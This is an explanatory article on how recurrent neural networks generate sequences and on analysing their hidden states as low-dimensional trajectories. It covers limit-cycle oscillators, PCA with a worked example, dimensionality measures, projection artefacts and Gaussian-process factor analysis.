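# Low-dimensional neural trajectories and how recurrent networks generate sequences

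## Recurrent networks, hidden states and the paths they trace

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose connections contain loops, so the activity of its units at one moment helps to set their activity at the next. These networks can produce sequences such as a line of handwriting, the commands for an arm movement, or a string of text. As a network runs, the activities of its units trace a path through a space with one dimension per unit. Trained networks often have hundreds of units, which is too many dimensions to picture, so researchers plot the path along a few chosen directions, usually two or three. The resulting curve is a low-dimensional neural trajectory. Neuroscientists draw the same kind of curve from recordings of living brains.

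### The update and the readout

Each unit holds one number, its activity. The hidden state h(t) is the list of all these numbers at time step t, so a network of 100 units has a hidden state with 100 entries. One rule moves it forward:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t))

Here u(t) is the input at step t, and F stays the same throughout a run. In the plainest design, F takes weighted sums of the old activities and the input, then passes each sum through a squashing function such as tanh, which keeps every activity between −1 and 1:

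h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + B u(t) + b)

The matrix W holds the strength of the connection from every unit to every other, B holds the input weights, and b is a constant offset for each unit. A separate rule, the readout, turns the hidden state into the network's output:

y(t) = C h(t) + d

Neuroscientists use nearly the same pair of equations. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* gives a version of the update without the squashing function as the simplest model of a neural population. Its second equation has the same form as the readout, but y(t) stands for measurements, such as each recorded neuron's spike count. Experimenters studying a brain have only y and must infer the state from it, whereas in an artificial network they can read h directly.

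### How a network generates a sequence

The last output in a sequence often does not determine the next one. In ABAC, the first A leads to B and the second to C. The psychologist Karl Lashley raised this problem in 1951 against theories in which each action triggers the next. Jordan (1986), in *Serial Order*, addressed it by separating a network's state from its output. A constant input, the "plan", selects the sequence. State units keep a fading trace of past outputs. At every step, each unit multiplies its old value by a constant and adds the latest output. A trained part of the network then maps the plan and state to the next output.

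His smallest example needs no plan and produces AAAB with five units, where A means that both output units are on and B that both are off. The two state units start at 0, and each rises to 1 after the first A, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third. Their sum is then 3.5, which for the first time exceeds the threshold of the fifth unit, and that unit switches the outputs off. The network can end the run of As because its state is different after each A, even though the outputs are the same.

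Many networks generate sequences with no input except their own previous output. A text generator of this kind emits a character, receives it as input and emits another. If the input u(t) is just the readout of the hidden state h(t), the update becomes h(t+1) = F(h(t), C h(t) + d), which contains no external input. Text generators usually draw each character at random from a set of probabilities, however, and that randomness comes from outside the network. A network can also run on a constant input, in which case all variation over time must come from the recurrent connections. Jordan's design combines a constant input, called the plan, with feedback of the output.

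Feeding a network's own outputs back to it can slow training. When Jordan taught a network all six orderings of three actions, it needed 334 training trials if its own outputs returned to the state units, and 145 if he supplied the correct outputs instead. After training, the state units receive the network's own outputs, and every small error returns with them. Whether these errors shrink or grow depends on whether states near the intended path move toward it or away from it.

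### A path that needs no projection

If each unit gets one axis, the hidden state is a point in the resulting state space, and a run of the network moves that point along a trajectory. For a network of two units the state space is a sheet of paper. A convenient example is the oscillator that Pasemann, Hild and Zahedi described in *SO(2)-Networks as Neural Oscillators*, and that Nachstedt, Wörgötter and Manoonpong, in *Adaptive Neural Oscillator with Synaptic Plasticity Enabling Fast Resonance Tuning*, later extended to drive a pendulum. The basic version has no input and no offsets:

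h₁(t+1) = tanh(α [cos φ · h₁(t) + sin φ · h₂(t)])

h₂(t+1) = tanh(α [−sin φ · h₁(t) + cos φ · h₂(t)])

At each step, the weights rotate the point clockwise around the origin by an angle φ and multiply its distance from the origin by α. The tanh then pulls the point inward, strongly if its values are large and barely if they are small. Nachstedt and colleagues set α to 1.01. If φ is 18 degrees, a lap takes about 20 steps.

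If the network starts at (0.01, 0), very close to the origin, the squashing has almost no effect. The distance from the origin grows by 1% a step, and the point spirals outward, doubling its distance about every 70 steps. If the network starts at (0.5, 0), one step reduces the distance to about 0.47, and it continues to shrink. Both spirals approach the same loop. For small x, tanh x is close to x − x³/3. The cubic term shortens the distance r by an average of r³/4 a step over a lap, while the weights lengthen it by 0.01r. The two effects cancel at r = 0.2, which agrees with the amplitude of approximately 0.2 that Nachstedt and colleagues report.

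In this drawing, the origin is a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged: h* = F(h*). It is unstable because nearby states move away from it. States near a stable fixed point return to it, while states near a saddle point approach it along some directions and move away along others. An attractor is a state or set of states on which nearby trajectories converge, and its basin is the region from which they converge. The loop at 0.2 is a type of attractor called a limit cycle.

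Time runs in discrete steps here, so the "loop" is a series of separate points. A path can repeat exactly, and *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) defines a k-cycle as k states that the update visits in turn before returning to the first. A path can also be quasi-periodic, which means it keeps landing on new points of one closed curve. The two are hard to tell apart when plotted. Nachstedt and colleagues describe their oscillator's output as quasi-periodic.

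When α is lowered to 0.99, the loop disappears, the origin becomes stable, and every path spirals into it. The motion that dies away as the network settles is called a transient. Transients in this network only shrink, but that is due to its particular weights. Bondanelli and Ostojic (2020), in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, studied how linear networks, which have no squashing function, behave after a brief input. In their simulations of 200 randomly connected units, activity faded from the start when the connections were weak. When the connections were stronger but the network was still stable, certain inputs sent the state further from equilibrium before it came back. A wide excursion in a plot therefore doesn't prove that there is an attractor in the region it reaches.

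The oscillator's weights come from a formula, but training can produce the same geometry. Jordan taught a network with two output units to step repeatedly around the corners of a square, then started it from points it had not been trained on. The path spiralled outward to the square from a point inside it and inward from a point outside. The network had learned a limit cycle with an unstable fixed point inside it, although the training examples specified only the four corners. Errors in the feedback shrink in such a network because the surrounding states lead back to the loop. Other two-unit networks settle instead of cycling. *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* (2019) includes a phase portrait, a drawing of the paths from many starting points, in which the hidden state converges to one of four stable fixed points.

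All of this motion is autonomous, meaning that the network produces it with no input or a constant one. A constant input can still change the paths the network's state follows. Jordan trained a second network to count up or down depending on whether its plan unit was set to 1 or −1, and each value produced its own cycle. At intermediate values, the network's state followed a complicated path. In the oscillating networks of *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), the input sets the frequency, and each frequency has its own loop around its own fixed point.

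Time-varying input can make the hidden state trace a loop even when every recurrent weight is zero. If two units receive a sine and a cosine wave, the state follows a closed loop much like the oscillator's, but the network contributes only the squashing nonlinearity. The motion stops when the input stops. Because similar loops can have entirely different causes, anyone interpreting one has to know what was driving the network when it appeared.

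### Why researchers look at the population

In the oscillator, unit 1's activity equals 0.1 twice in every cycle, once while rising, when unit 2 is near 0.17, and once while falling, when unit 2 is near −0.17. Determining the position in the cycle therefore requires the activity of both units.

The difficulty is worse in larger networks, because one unit may respond to several things at once. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* examines a network trained on stimuli that have both colour and motion, with a cue indicating which of the two matters. About 21.6% of its units responded to both the task rule and the stimulus, and a further 11.6% responded to both rule cues. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, the term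 first described neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in complex cognitive tasks. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* found mixed selectivity in 99.9% of 1,000 simulated units in a reservoir, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed and in which only the readout learns.

These percentages are not comparable. The reservoir study counted any unit whose response to one task variable depended reliably on another, however slightly. The colour-and-motion study also counted units that responded to both directions of motion as mixed, which is a much looser criterion. High percentages are unsurprising because readouts and recurrent connections both sum over many units, so a variable that lies along a direction combining several units is as easy to read out as one that lies along a single unit's axis. Little in training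 favours one unit per variable. Jordan saw an advantage in this, because patterns spread across a set of units can represent many more items than a scheme that assigns one unit to each item.

Experimenters used to deal with mixed responses by choosing cells that respond to the same stimulus and averaging their firing rates. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes this common practice, which discards much of the variety among the cells. To plot a trajectory, researchers instead keep all the units and look for a few directions along which their joint activity varies.

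### Two sources of the practice

Trajectory plots of artificial networks come partly from connectionism, the research programme of the 1980s that modelled thought with networks of simple units. Jordan's report already treats a learned sequence as a path in state space with attractors around it. Elman (1990) took up the same problem of serial order with a network that received a copy of its previous hidden-unit activity at each step, and in his 1991 study he traced sentences through the space of that activity. These researchers could inspect every unit in the networks they had built, but they could not easily interpret the patterns that training had produced.

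Neurophysiologists who studied the motor cortex, which helps to produce voluntary movement, traditionally described each neuron by its tuning, meaning how its firing depended on muscle activity or on features of the movement. *Embodied sensorimotor control* recounts how individual responses turned out to combine several of these variables and to change over time, in ways that differed from cell to cell. Meanwhile, experimenters became able to record more neurons at once. Machado, Kauvar and Deisseroth (2022), in *Multiregion neuronal activity*, describe a shift over the preceding decade towards a "population doctrine", which treats the group of neurons as the unit that computes. *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System* points out that theories of rhythm generation in the spinal cord had used the dynamical part of this idea decades earlier.

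To extract population paths from noisy recordings, neuroscientists used principal component analysis and methods such as Gaussian-process factor analysis, which smooths activity over time while reducing its dimensionality. They later applied similar tools to artificial networks trained on laboratory tasks. These networks are in some ways much easier to study than brains, because researchers can see every unit and weight, repeat a run exactly, and set the network to any state and watch what follows. Researchers can therefore directly test claims about how such a network works, which is seldom possible with a brain.

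Researchers still disagree about how much a trajectory explains. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* distinguishes a strong view, on which paths in state space are full explanations and the parts that implement them hardly matter, from a weak view, on which they are useful descriptions that may point towards a mechanism. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026), which studies artificial networks trained to remember a location on a track, shares the caution of the weak view. Along the first two principal components, the networks' activity formed a loop that mapped onto positions on the track. An analysis of fixed points also found attractors that fitted the task, with one ahead of the represented position during movement and a line of them that held the position during stops. The paper nevertheless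 calls these analyses "correlative" and leaves open whether the low-dimensional activity is enough to explain the computation.

A projection discards most of the coordinates of the internal state, so we need to ask what a projected path shows about that state. We also need to ask, separately, when such a path supports a claim about the mechanism in the network that produces the sequence.

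## Computing a trajectory with principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to choose the axes for plotting a trajectory. It finds the direction in state space along which the recorded states vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which the remaining variation is greatest, and so on. These directions are the principal components, and the first two or three become the axes of the plot.

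### The procedure

The researcher first runs the network, usually many times with different inputs or starting states, and records the hidden state at every step. For N units and K runs of T steps, stacking the runs on top of one another gives a table with M = KT rows, one for each recorded state, and N columns, one for each unit. Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026), in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, built such tables from 10 batches of 64 test sequences.

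The next step is to subtract each unit's mean, so that the analysis describes variation around the average state:

h̄ = (1/M) Σᵢ hᵢ

The covariance matrix then records how the units vary together:

C = (1/M) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each unit. Every other entry is positive if two units tend to rise and fall together, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Some authors divide by M − 1 instead of M, and *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) gives both versions. The choice multiplies every variance by the same factor, so it doesn't change the directions or their shares of the variance.

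The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches or shrinks without turning:

C vₖ = λₖ vₖ

Each vₖ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of the recorded states along vₖ, and dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of variance that the component explains. By convention λ₁ is the largest. The coordinate of a state along component k is

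pₖ(t) = vₖᵀ (h(t) − h̄)

To compute the coordinate along vₖ, the researcher multiplies each unit's departure from its mean by that unit's weight in vₖ and adds up the results. *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) describes this as an orthogonal change of basis. Keeping all N coordinates only rotates or mirrors the cloud of states, so every distance stays the same. Information is lost only if the researcher drops coordinates.

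The last step is to plot p₁ against p₂ and join the points in time order. The earlier steps don't use time order, so shuffling the rows of the table would leave C and its eigenvectors unchanged. The recorded states are separate points, and the lines between them are added. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, drew sentences as paths in this way, adding the lines to show the order of movement.

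### Three units, four states

Take a network of three units that passes through (1, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0.5), (−1, 0, −0.5) and (0, −1, −0.5). Each unit's activities sum to zero, so the mean is already zero. The rows of the covariance matrix are (0.5, 0, 0.25), (0, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and its eigenvectors and eigenvalues are

v₁ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, λ₁ = 0.75

v₂ = (1, −1, 0)/√2, λ₂ = 0.5

v₃ = (1, 1, −2)/√6, λ₃ = 0

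The first component accounts for 60% of the total variance of 1.25, and the second for the other 40%. The third accounts for none, because unit 3's activity is always half the sum of the other two, so the four states lie in a plane. Their coordinates in that plane are as follows.

| Step | State | p₁ | p₂ | State rebuilt from p₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0.5) | 0.87 | 0.71 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
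| 2 | (0, 1, 0.5) | 0.87 | −0.71 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | (−1, 0, −0.5) | −0.87 | −0.71 | (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| 4 | (0, −1, −0.5) | −0.87 | 0.71 | (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |

The path runs clockwise around three sides of a rectangle, and around the fourth if the network then returns to its first state. The clockwise direction is arbitrary, because if v₂ is an eigenvector then so is −v₂, and software may return either one. With −v₂, the same path runs anticlockwise. The directions of two paths in the same plot can still be compared, because changing the sign reverses both.

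*Seven confluence principles* points out that when eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the corresponding eigenvectors within the subspace they span works equally well. For example, a circular path has equal variance in every direction of its plane, so the plane is well defined but the two axes in it are arbitrary.

The last column of the table uses the inverse map, which turns plotted coordinates back into unit activities:

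ĥ(t) = h̄ + p₁(t)v₁ + p₂(t)v₂ + … + p_d(t)v_d

where d is the number of components kept. For the first state, p₁v₁ is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and p₂v₂ is (0.5, −0.5, 0), and together they restore (1, 0, 0.5) exactly. With p₁ alone, the rebuilt state misses by (0.5, −0.5, 0), a squared distance of 0.5. The other three states miss by the same amount, so the average squared error is 0.5, which equals the discarded eigenvalue. This holds in general: the average squared error is the sum of the eigenvalues left out. Choosing the directions of greatest variance is therefore the same as choosing the flat projection with the smallest squared error, a result that *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2019) derives.

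The inverse map gives a network state for any point in the plot, including points the network never reached. For example, it maps the centre of the rectangle to (0, 0, 0). An experiment can start the network in such a state, but the network may never reach it by itself.

### Choices that change the picture

The analyst has to choose which states to put in the table, and in what form. Suppose the network above runs its loop under two instructions that shift every state along v₃, one by 1 and the other by −1. With both sets of runs in one table, the variances are 1 along v₃, 0.75 along v₁ and 0.5 along v₂. The first component is now v₃, which separates the instructions, and the second is v₁, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out v₂. The plot still captures 78% of the variance, but under each instruction the state appears to move up and down a vertical line instead of around a loop.

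Running PCA separately for each instruction would recover both rectangles, but it would hide the distance of 2 between the loops and would produce the same rectangle even for loops in quite different planes. Subtracting each instruction's mean before pooling the runs would put the two loops on top of each other on common axes. All of these plots are valid, but readers can't tell whether the distance between two paths means anything unless they know which procedure produced the plot.

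Published studies fit PCA to pooled or separate sets of states depending on their purpose. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, pooled the states from hundreds of test phrases, so all the paths share the same axes. Voce and colleagues fitted a separate PCA for each part of their model, stage of training, task and random seed. Separate fits are adequate for counting dimensions, which was their aim, but the first component at one stage may point in a different direction from the first component at the next. *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives* (2025) fits a separate PCA to the states of a 512-unit network in each episode, then averages the dimension counts. This average leaves out variation between episodes. If each episode stayed in its own plane, the average would be at most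 2, even if the planes together spanned many more dimensions.

The axes can be fitted to one set of runs and used to plot another. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (2026) fitted its axes to runs of a 64-unit network with zero input, then projected onto them the states from 20,000 separate trials, each recorded one step before a cue arrived. The strength of the network's response to the cue varied across the PCA plane with a gradient of 0.254, compared with 0.255 and 0.268 for two other projection methods. The paper suggests that the methods agree because a network trained on a simple task is itself low-dimensional. If so, they may not agree for networks trained on harder tasks. The study also rescaled the plotted coordinates to equal variance, which would turn the rectangle in the worked example into a square.

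Averaging over trials before PCA removes whatever differs from trial to trial. *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (2026) averages within each condition to improve the signal-to-noise ratio, while *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* uses 5,000 time steps of raw activity with no averaging. The main danger of averaging is that trials may differ in timing. If two trials follow the four-state loop half a lap apart, their states average to (0, 0, 0) at every step, as (1, 0, 0.5) and (−1, 0, −0.5) do. The averaged path is then a single point, even though the network went around the loop in both trials.

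Skipping the subtraction of the mean has an equally large effect. Adding a constant activity of 1 to each unit in the example would not change the centred analysis. Without centring, a single direction would account for 88% of the summed squares, and it would mostly reflect the constant offset. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) distinguishes subtracting each unit's mean over stimuli, the usual practice, from subtracting the mean over all units for each stimulus. The paper calls the resulting quantities task dimensionality and neuron dimensionality, respectively.

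The scale of each unit matters because units whose activity varies more have more influence on the principal components. Doubling the activity of unit 3 in the example changes the shares from 60% and 40% to 75% and 25%. Dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation, which amounts to using correlations instead of covariances, gives 67% and 33% regardless of the original scales. However, a unit whose activity barely changes then counts as much as one whose activity varies widely.

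A researcher can record either a unit's summed input, before the squashing function, or its activity afterwards. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, distinguish the two. In their networks, the summed inputs lie in a flat subspace, which the squashing function bends. The same bending appears if the four states of the example are treated as summed inputs, along with a fifth, (1, 1, 1), which lies in the same plane. After tanh, unit 3 is 0.61 times the sum of the other two in the first four states but 0.5 times the sum in the fifth, so no single plane contains all five. A PCA plot and any linear analysis of the network's update laid over it should therefore use the same quantity.

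A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries two vectors from one step to the next: an output h and a memory c, which the network partly erases and rewrites through learned gates. Aitken and colleagues treated both as the state, so their LSTMs with 256 numbers in each vector had states of 512 numbers. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues define the state as the output of the hidden layer, with one number per unit, which leaves out c. But the next state depends on both vectors, so two runs with the same h and different c can diverge. If the two vectors are combined, c may dominate the principal components, because its entries can grow larger than those of h, which stay between −1 and 1.

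### Counting dimensions

Papers often summarise a trajectory by the number of dimensions it occupies. A common method is to set a variance threshold and count the principal components needed to reach it. Voce and colleagues write d₉₅ for the number needed to reach 95% of the variance. In the worked example, d₉₅ is 2, while a threshold of 60% or less would give 1.

The participation ratio avoids a cut-off:

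PR = (Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is D, so it is 1 when one component holds all the variance. For the example it is 1.25² / (0.75² + 0.5²) = 1.5625 / 0.8125, or about 1.92, slightly below 2 because the two components are unequal. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) writes the same quantity as Tr(C)²/Tr(C²), where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Tr(C²) is the sum of the squares of all the entries in C, so PR can be computed without finding the eigenvalues.

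These measures can give very different results. If one component holds 70% of the variance and 30 others hold 1% each, the activity spans 31 dimensions and it takes 26 components to reach 95% of the variance, but the participation ratio is only about 2.0. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, which gives large ones far more weight, whereas reaching a high variance threshold can require many small components. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) describes a similar case in the signals that one neural population passes to another, where a formally ten-dimensional subspace may have an effective dimensionality close to two. With a flat spectrum, the participation ratio is higher than the threshold count. If 40 components hold equal shares, PR is 40 and d₉₅ is 38.

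Aitken and colleagues compared several measures of dimensionality on networks that sorted artificial phrases into between 2 and 10 classes. They expected N − 1 dimensions for N classes, because the network needs only the relative scores. The 95% threshold and the participation ratio matched this prediction best, ahead of measures based on distances between neighbouring states. This is a reason to use the two measures on similar networks, but it isn't independent support for the prediction, because the researchers chose them for their agreement with it. They also expected a fixed threshold to fail as the number of classes grows. With more than 20 equally important dimensions, each holds less than 5% of the variance, so a 95% threshold can miss one.

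Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues applied the 95% threshold to networks that sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The N − 1 rule gives six dimensions. The number of components needed to reach the threshold depended on the sizes of the network's layers, and some networks needed fewer than six without any loss of accuracy. One of these had 16 hidden units and needed five components. It may have solved the task with five directions, or it may have used a sixth that held too little variance to count. Only experiments on the running network, which a later section covers, can distinguish the two.

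The number of recorded states also limits how many nonzero eigenvalues the covariance matrix can have. *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* (2026) estimated covariances from 200 states in networks of up to 12,000 units, and notes that 200 centred states can produce at most 199 nonzero eigenvalues. The components' shares of the variance also varied greatly with network size. For one random seed and one activation function, the leading component accounted for 99.7% of the variance of the units' inputs in a network of 4,000 units, and 18.2% in a network of 12,000. The electric-fish study checked for a related problem by recomputing its participation ratio on random subsets of 5% to 100% of the units, with 30 draws at each size.

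### Flat subspaces and curved surfaces

PCA recovers the right subspace exactly when the states lie in a flat one, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin. The eigenvalues for directions outside the subspace are then zero, as in the worked example, and the remaining eigenvectors span it. *Multi-Sensor Fusion via Reduction of Dimensionality* (2012) gives a slightly looser condition, that the data must lie on or near a linear subspace.

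Noise need not spoil the result if it is equally strong in every direction. Probabilistic PCA, which *Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (2014) credits to Tipping and Bishop and to Roweis, makes this precise. The model assumes that each state comes from a few hidden Gaussian variables z:

h = A z + b + ε

where A maps the hidden variables to the units, b is an offset, and ε is independent Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in each unit. If the hidden variables have unit variance and are independent, the covariance is AAᵀ + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. The noise adds σ² to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors alone. The subspace that makes the observed states most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate, is the one spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the sample covariance. As *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) notes,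 the fit coincides with ordinary PCA as σ² goes to zero.

In the worked example, adding noise of variance 0.1 to each unit would change the expected eigenvalues to 0.85, 0.6 and 0.1 but leave the three directions unchanged. Adding noise of variance 2 to unit 3 alone would make the first component point almost entirely along that unit, with a weight about seven times that of either other unit. The first two components would then no longer span the plane of the loop. Factor analysis handles such cases better because it gives each unit its own noise variance.

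PCA finds straight axes, so it cannot recover a variable that follows a curve. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) illustrates this failure with a point on a turning wheel. The angle alone specifies the point's position, but PCA returns two straight axes. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish intrinsic from embedding dimensionality. Intrinsic dimensionality is the smallest number of continuous variables that can specify a position on a surface. Embedding dimensionality is the number of flat dimensions the surface extends into. A flat ring has an intrinsic dimensionality of 1 and an embedding dimensionality of 2, and a warped ring has an embedding dimensionality of 3 or more. Jazayeri and Ostojic cite recordings of the cells that track a rodent's head direction,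 whose activity formed a ring twisted through many more than two dimensions.

PCA measures the dimension of the flat space that contains the states, although Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues call the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance "intrinsic". One way to estimate the intrinsic dimension, that of the surface the states lie on, is to run PCA on small neighbourhoods, where a curved surface is nearly flat. Aitken and colleagues picked a random state, applied PCA to it and its k nearest neighbours, and averaged the participation ratio over several such picks. The result depends on k. PCA can also produce smooth curves from random or merely smooth data, so such curves in a plot of components need careful interpretation.

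### Paths that only seem to cross

A plot of two components often shows a path crossing itself or another path. To see why the states need not meet, take three units whose activities follow

(sin θ, 0.8 sin 2θ, 0.2 cos θ)

as θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees. The three activities are uncorrelated over a full lap, with variances of 0.5, 0.32 and 0.02, so the principal components are simply the three units' axes. The first two hold 97.6% of the variance, and the path drawn along them is a figure of eight that crosses itself at (0, 0). The state passes that point at θ = 0 and again at θ = 180 degrees. Unit 3 is at 0.2 the first time and −0.2 the second, so the two states are 0.4 apart and the full path never touches itself.

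The dimension counts don't show this. The participation ratio is 2.0 and d₉₅ is 2, although the curve has one degree of freedom and extends into three dimensions. A 99% threshold would give 3. The small third component determines which branch of the eight the network follows next.

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues split each state into a part within the chosen subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The projection discards the perpendicular part, so states that differ only in that part project to the same point. To avoid this ambiguity, they build networks whose connections, inputs and noise can move the state only within the subspace. If such a network starts in the subspace, it stays there, and each projected point corresponds to exactly one state.

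If a network is autonomous and its update has no randomness, each state has exactly one successor. Two paths that reach the same state therefore coincide from then on, so paths that separate after an apparent crossing must have been in different states at that point. Real crossings are possible when the input changes. For example, two sentences can bring a network to the same state, and different next words can then send it in different directions.

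Lines between points can also cross when the projection has lost nothing. If the four states of the worked example came in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, the first and last lines would be the diagonals of the rectangle and would cross at its centre, a state the network never occupied. To check a crossing in a plot, a researcher can measure the distance in all N dimensions between the recorded states on either side of it.

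## Projections that use time, rotation or task variables

PCA doesn't use the order in which a network visited its states or what the network was doing at the time. Other methods use this information to choose the axes. Gaussian-process factor analysis favours smooth paths, jPCA finds axes that capture rotation, and targeted and demixed projections find directions tied to a task variable such as a stimulus or a choice. Nonlinear embeddings don't use straight axes. These methods can reveal structure that PCA spreads over several components, but their assumptions shape the plotted path even when the network doesn't satisfy them.

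### Gaussian-process factor analysis

To recover the trajectory of a single trial from noisy spikes, neuroscientists often smoothed each neuron's firing over time and then applied PCA. They had to choose the amount of smoothing before they looked for the axes. Yu, Cunningham and colleagues (2009) combined the two steps in *Gaussian-Process Factor Analysis for Low-Dimensional Single-Trial Analysis of Neural Population Activity*. Their model, Gaussian-process factor analysis (GPFA), estimates the axes, the noise in each neuron and the amount of smoothing together.

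The input is a table of activity over time for each trial. Yu and colleagues counted the spikes of 61 recorded units in 20-millisecond bins and took square roots, which makes the noise roughly equal at high and low firing rates. In an artificial network, the hidden states h(t) take the place of the counts. The model treats them as a linear readout of p latent variables z(t), where p is smaller than the number of units:

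h(t) = A z(t) + b + ε(t), with ε(t) ~ N(0, R)

The last term is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance R. As in ordinary factor analysis, R is diagonal, so the latents have to account for anything that several units do together. GPFA adds a prior on how each latent changes over time:

zᵢ ~ N(0, Kᵢ)

Kᵢ(t₁, t₂) = σ_f² exp(−(t₁ − t₂)² / 2τᵢ²) + σ_n² δ(t₁, t₂)

Here zᵢ lists the values of latent i at all T steps, and Kᵢ gives the expected covariance between its values at any two steps. The symbol δ equals 1 if the two steps are the same and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues fixed σ_n² at 0.001 and σ_f² at 0.999, so the timescale τᵢ is the only part of the prior learned from the data. The correlation is then about 0.61 between values one timescale apart and about 0.01 between values three timescales apart.

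At the start, the researcher knows neither the latents nor the parameters. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between them. In the E-step, it holds A, b, R and the timescales fixed and works out how probable each possible latent path is, given the recorded activity. Everything in the model is Gaussian, so this calculation is exact, and the average path is

ẑ = K Aᵀ (A K Aᵀ + R)⁻¹ (h − b)

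where each symbol now covers all the time steps at once. In the M-step, the algorithm uses this distribution over paths to update the parameters. A, b and R have direct formulas, while a gradient search adjusts each timescale.

EM converges to a local optimum, so the starting values can matter. When Yu and colleagues started the timescales at 50, 100, 150 or 200 milliseconds, the fitted timescales differed somewhat but the extracted paths were very similar. The amount of computation grows with the cube of both p and T, which makes long runs difficult.

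The raw latents make a poor plot. The columns of A can have any length and need not be perpendicular, so a distance between two values of z doesn't correspond to a distance in state space. Yu and colleagues correct this by orthonormalisation, using the singular value decomposition A = U D Vᵀ:

z̃(t) = D Vᵀ z(t)

Since A z(t) equals U z̃(t), the fitted activity stays the same. The columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, so distances between values of z̃ match distances between the corresponding noise-free states. The new coordinates are ordered by the covariance they explain, as principal components are. Each one mixes several of the original latents, and therefore several timescales.

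Yu and colleagues compared methods on recordings from a monkey planning and making reaches. They predicted each unit's activity on held-out trials from the activity of the other units. Smoothing followed by PCA gave the largest errors, factor analysis gave smaller ones, and GPFA gave the smallest. The best version had 15 latents and kept only the top ten orthonormalised coordinates.

In the same data, the spread of states across trials for one reach target shrank between the target's appearance and the signal to move. It shrank by a factor of 1.34 per dimension across all ten coordinates but only 1.01 in the top three, so a three-dimensional plot would have shown almost no convergence.

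### What smoothing does to a sudden change

GPFA's estimate for one step draws on later steps as well as earlier ones. Consider a model with a single latent. If a is its column of A, the units at step t give a separate estimate m(t) of the latent, with error variance s² = 1/(aᵀR⁻¹a). The estimate for the whole run is then

ẑ = K (K + s² I)⁻¹ m

which is a weighted average of m over neighbouring steps. Ten units that each have a weight of 1 and a noise variance of 1 give s² = 0.1.

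Suppose τ is 5 steps and the latent stays at −1 for a long time, then jumps to 1 in a single step and stays there. Averaged over the noise, the estimates for the last five steps before the jump are about −1.12, −1.03, −0.84, −0.56 and −0.20, and those for the first five steps after it are about 0.20, 0.56, 0.84, 1.03 and 1.12. The estimates form a ramp that starts before the network changes, passes through states the network never occupied, and overshoots at both ends. A researcher reading the timing from this plot might wrongly conclude that the network prepares for the switch.

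The distortion shrinks as the noise falls. With 10,000 such units, s² falls to 0.0001 and the first estimate after the jump is about 0.93, so the estimate preserves most of the jump. Fitting the timescale also helps, because frequent jumps lead to a shorter fitted τ. But each latent has one timescale for the whole run, and no single value suits a latent that drifts slowly for 100 steps and then switches in one step.

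An artificial network without noise also has no randomness for R to capture. R instead absorbs whatever activity the latents leave out, and GPFA smooths the path as if that activity were noise. A researcher who can read the hidden states exactly has less reason to use GPFA and can always check its path against the raw states. Yu and colleagues mention hidden Markov models for a state that jumps among a few values. These models assume such jumps, so they show when the state switches but not the path it takes between values.

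Yu and colleagues tested GPFA on relatively smooth activity, from the reaches and from a simulation that mixed three sine waves in 61 noisy channels. GPFA's error above the lowest achievable level was 34% to 59% smaller than that of the best two-step method. Sine waves suit GPFA's smooth prior, so these gains may not carry over to a network that emits one character at a time and may change state sharply with each character.

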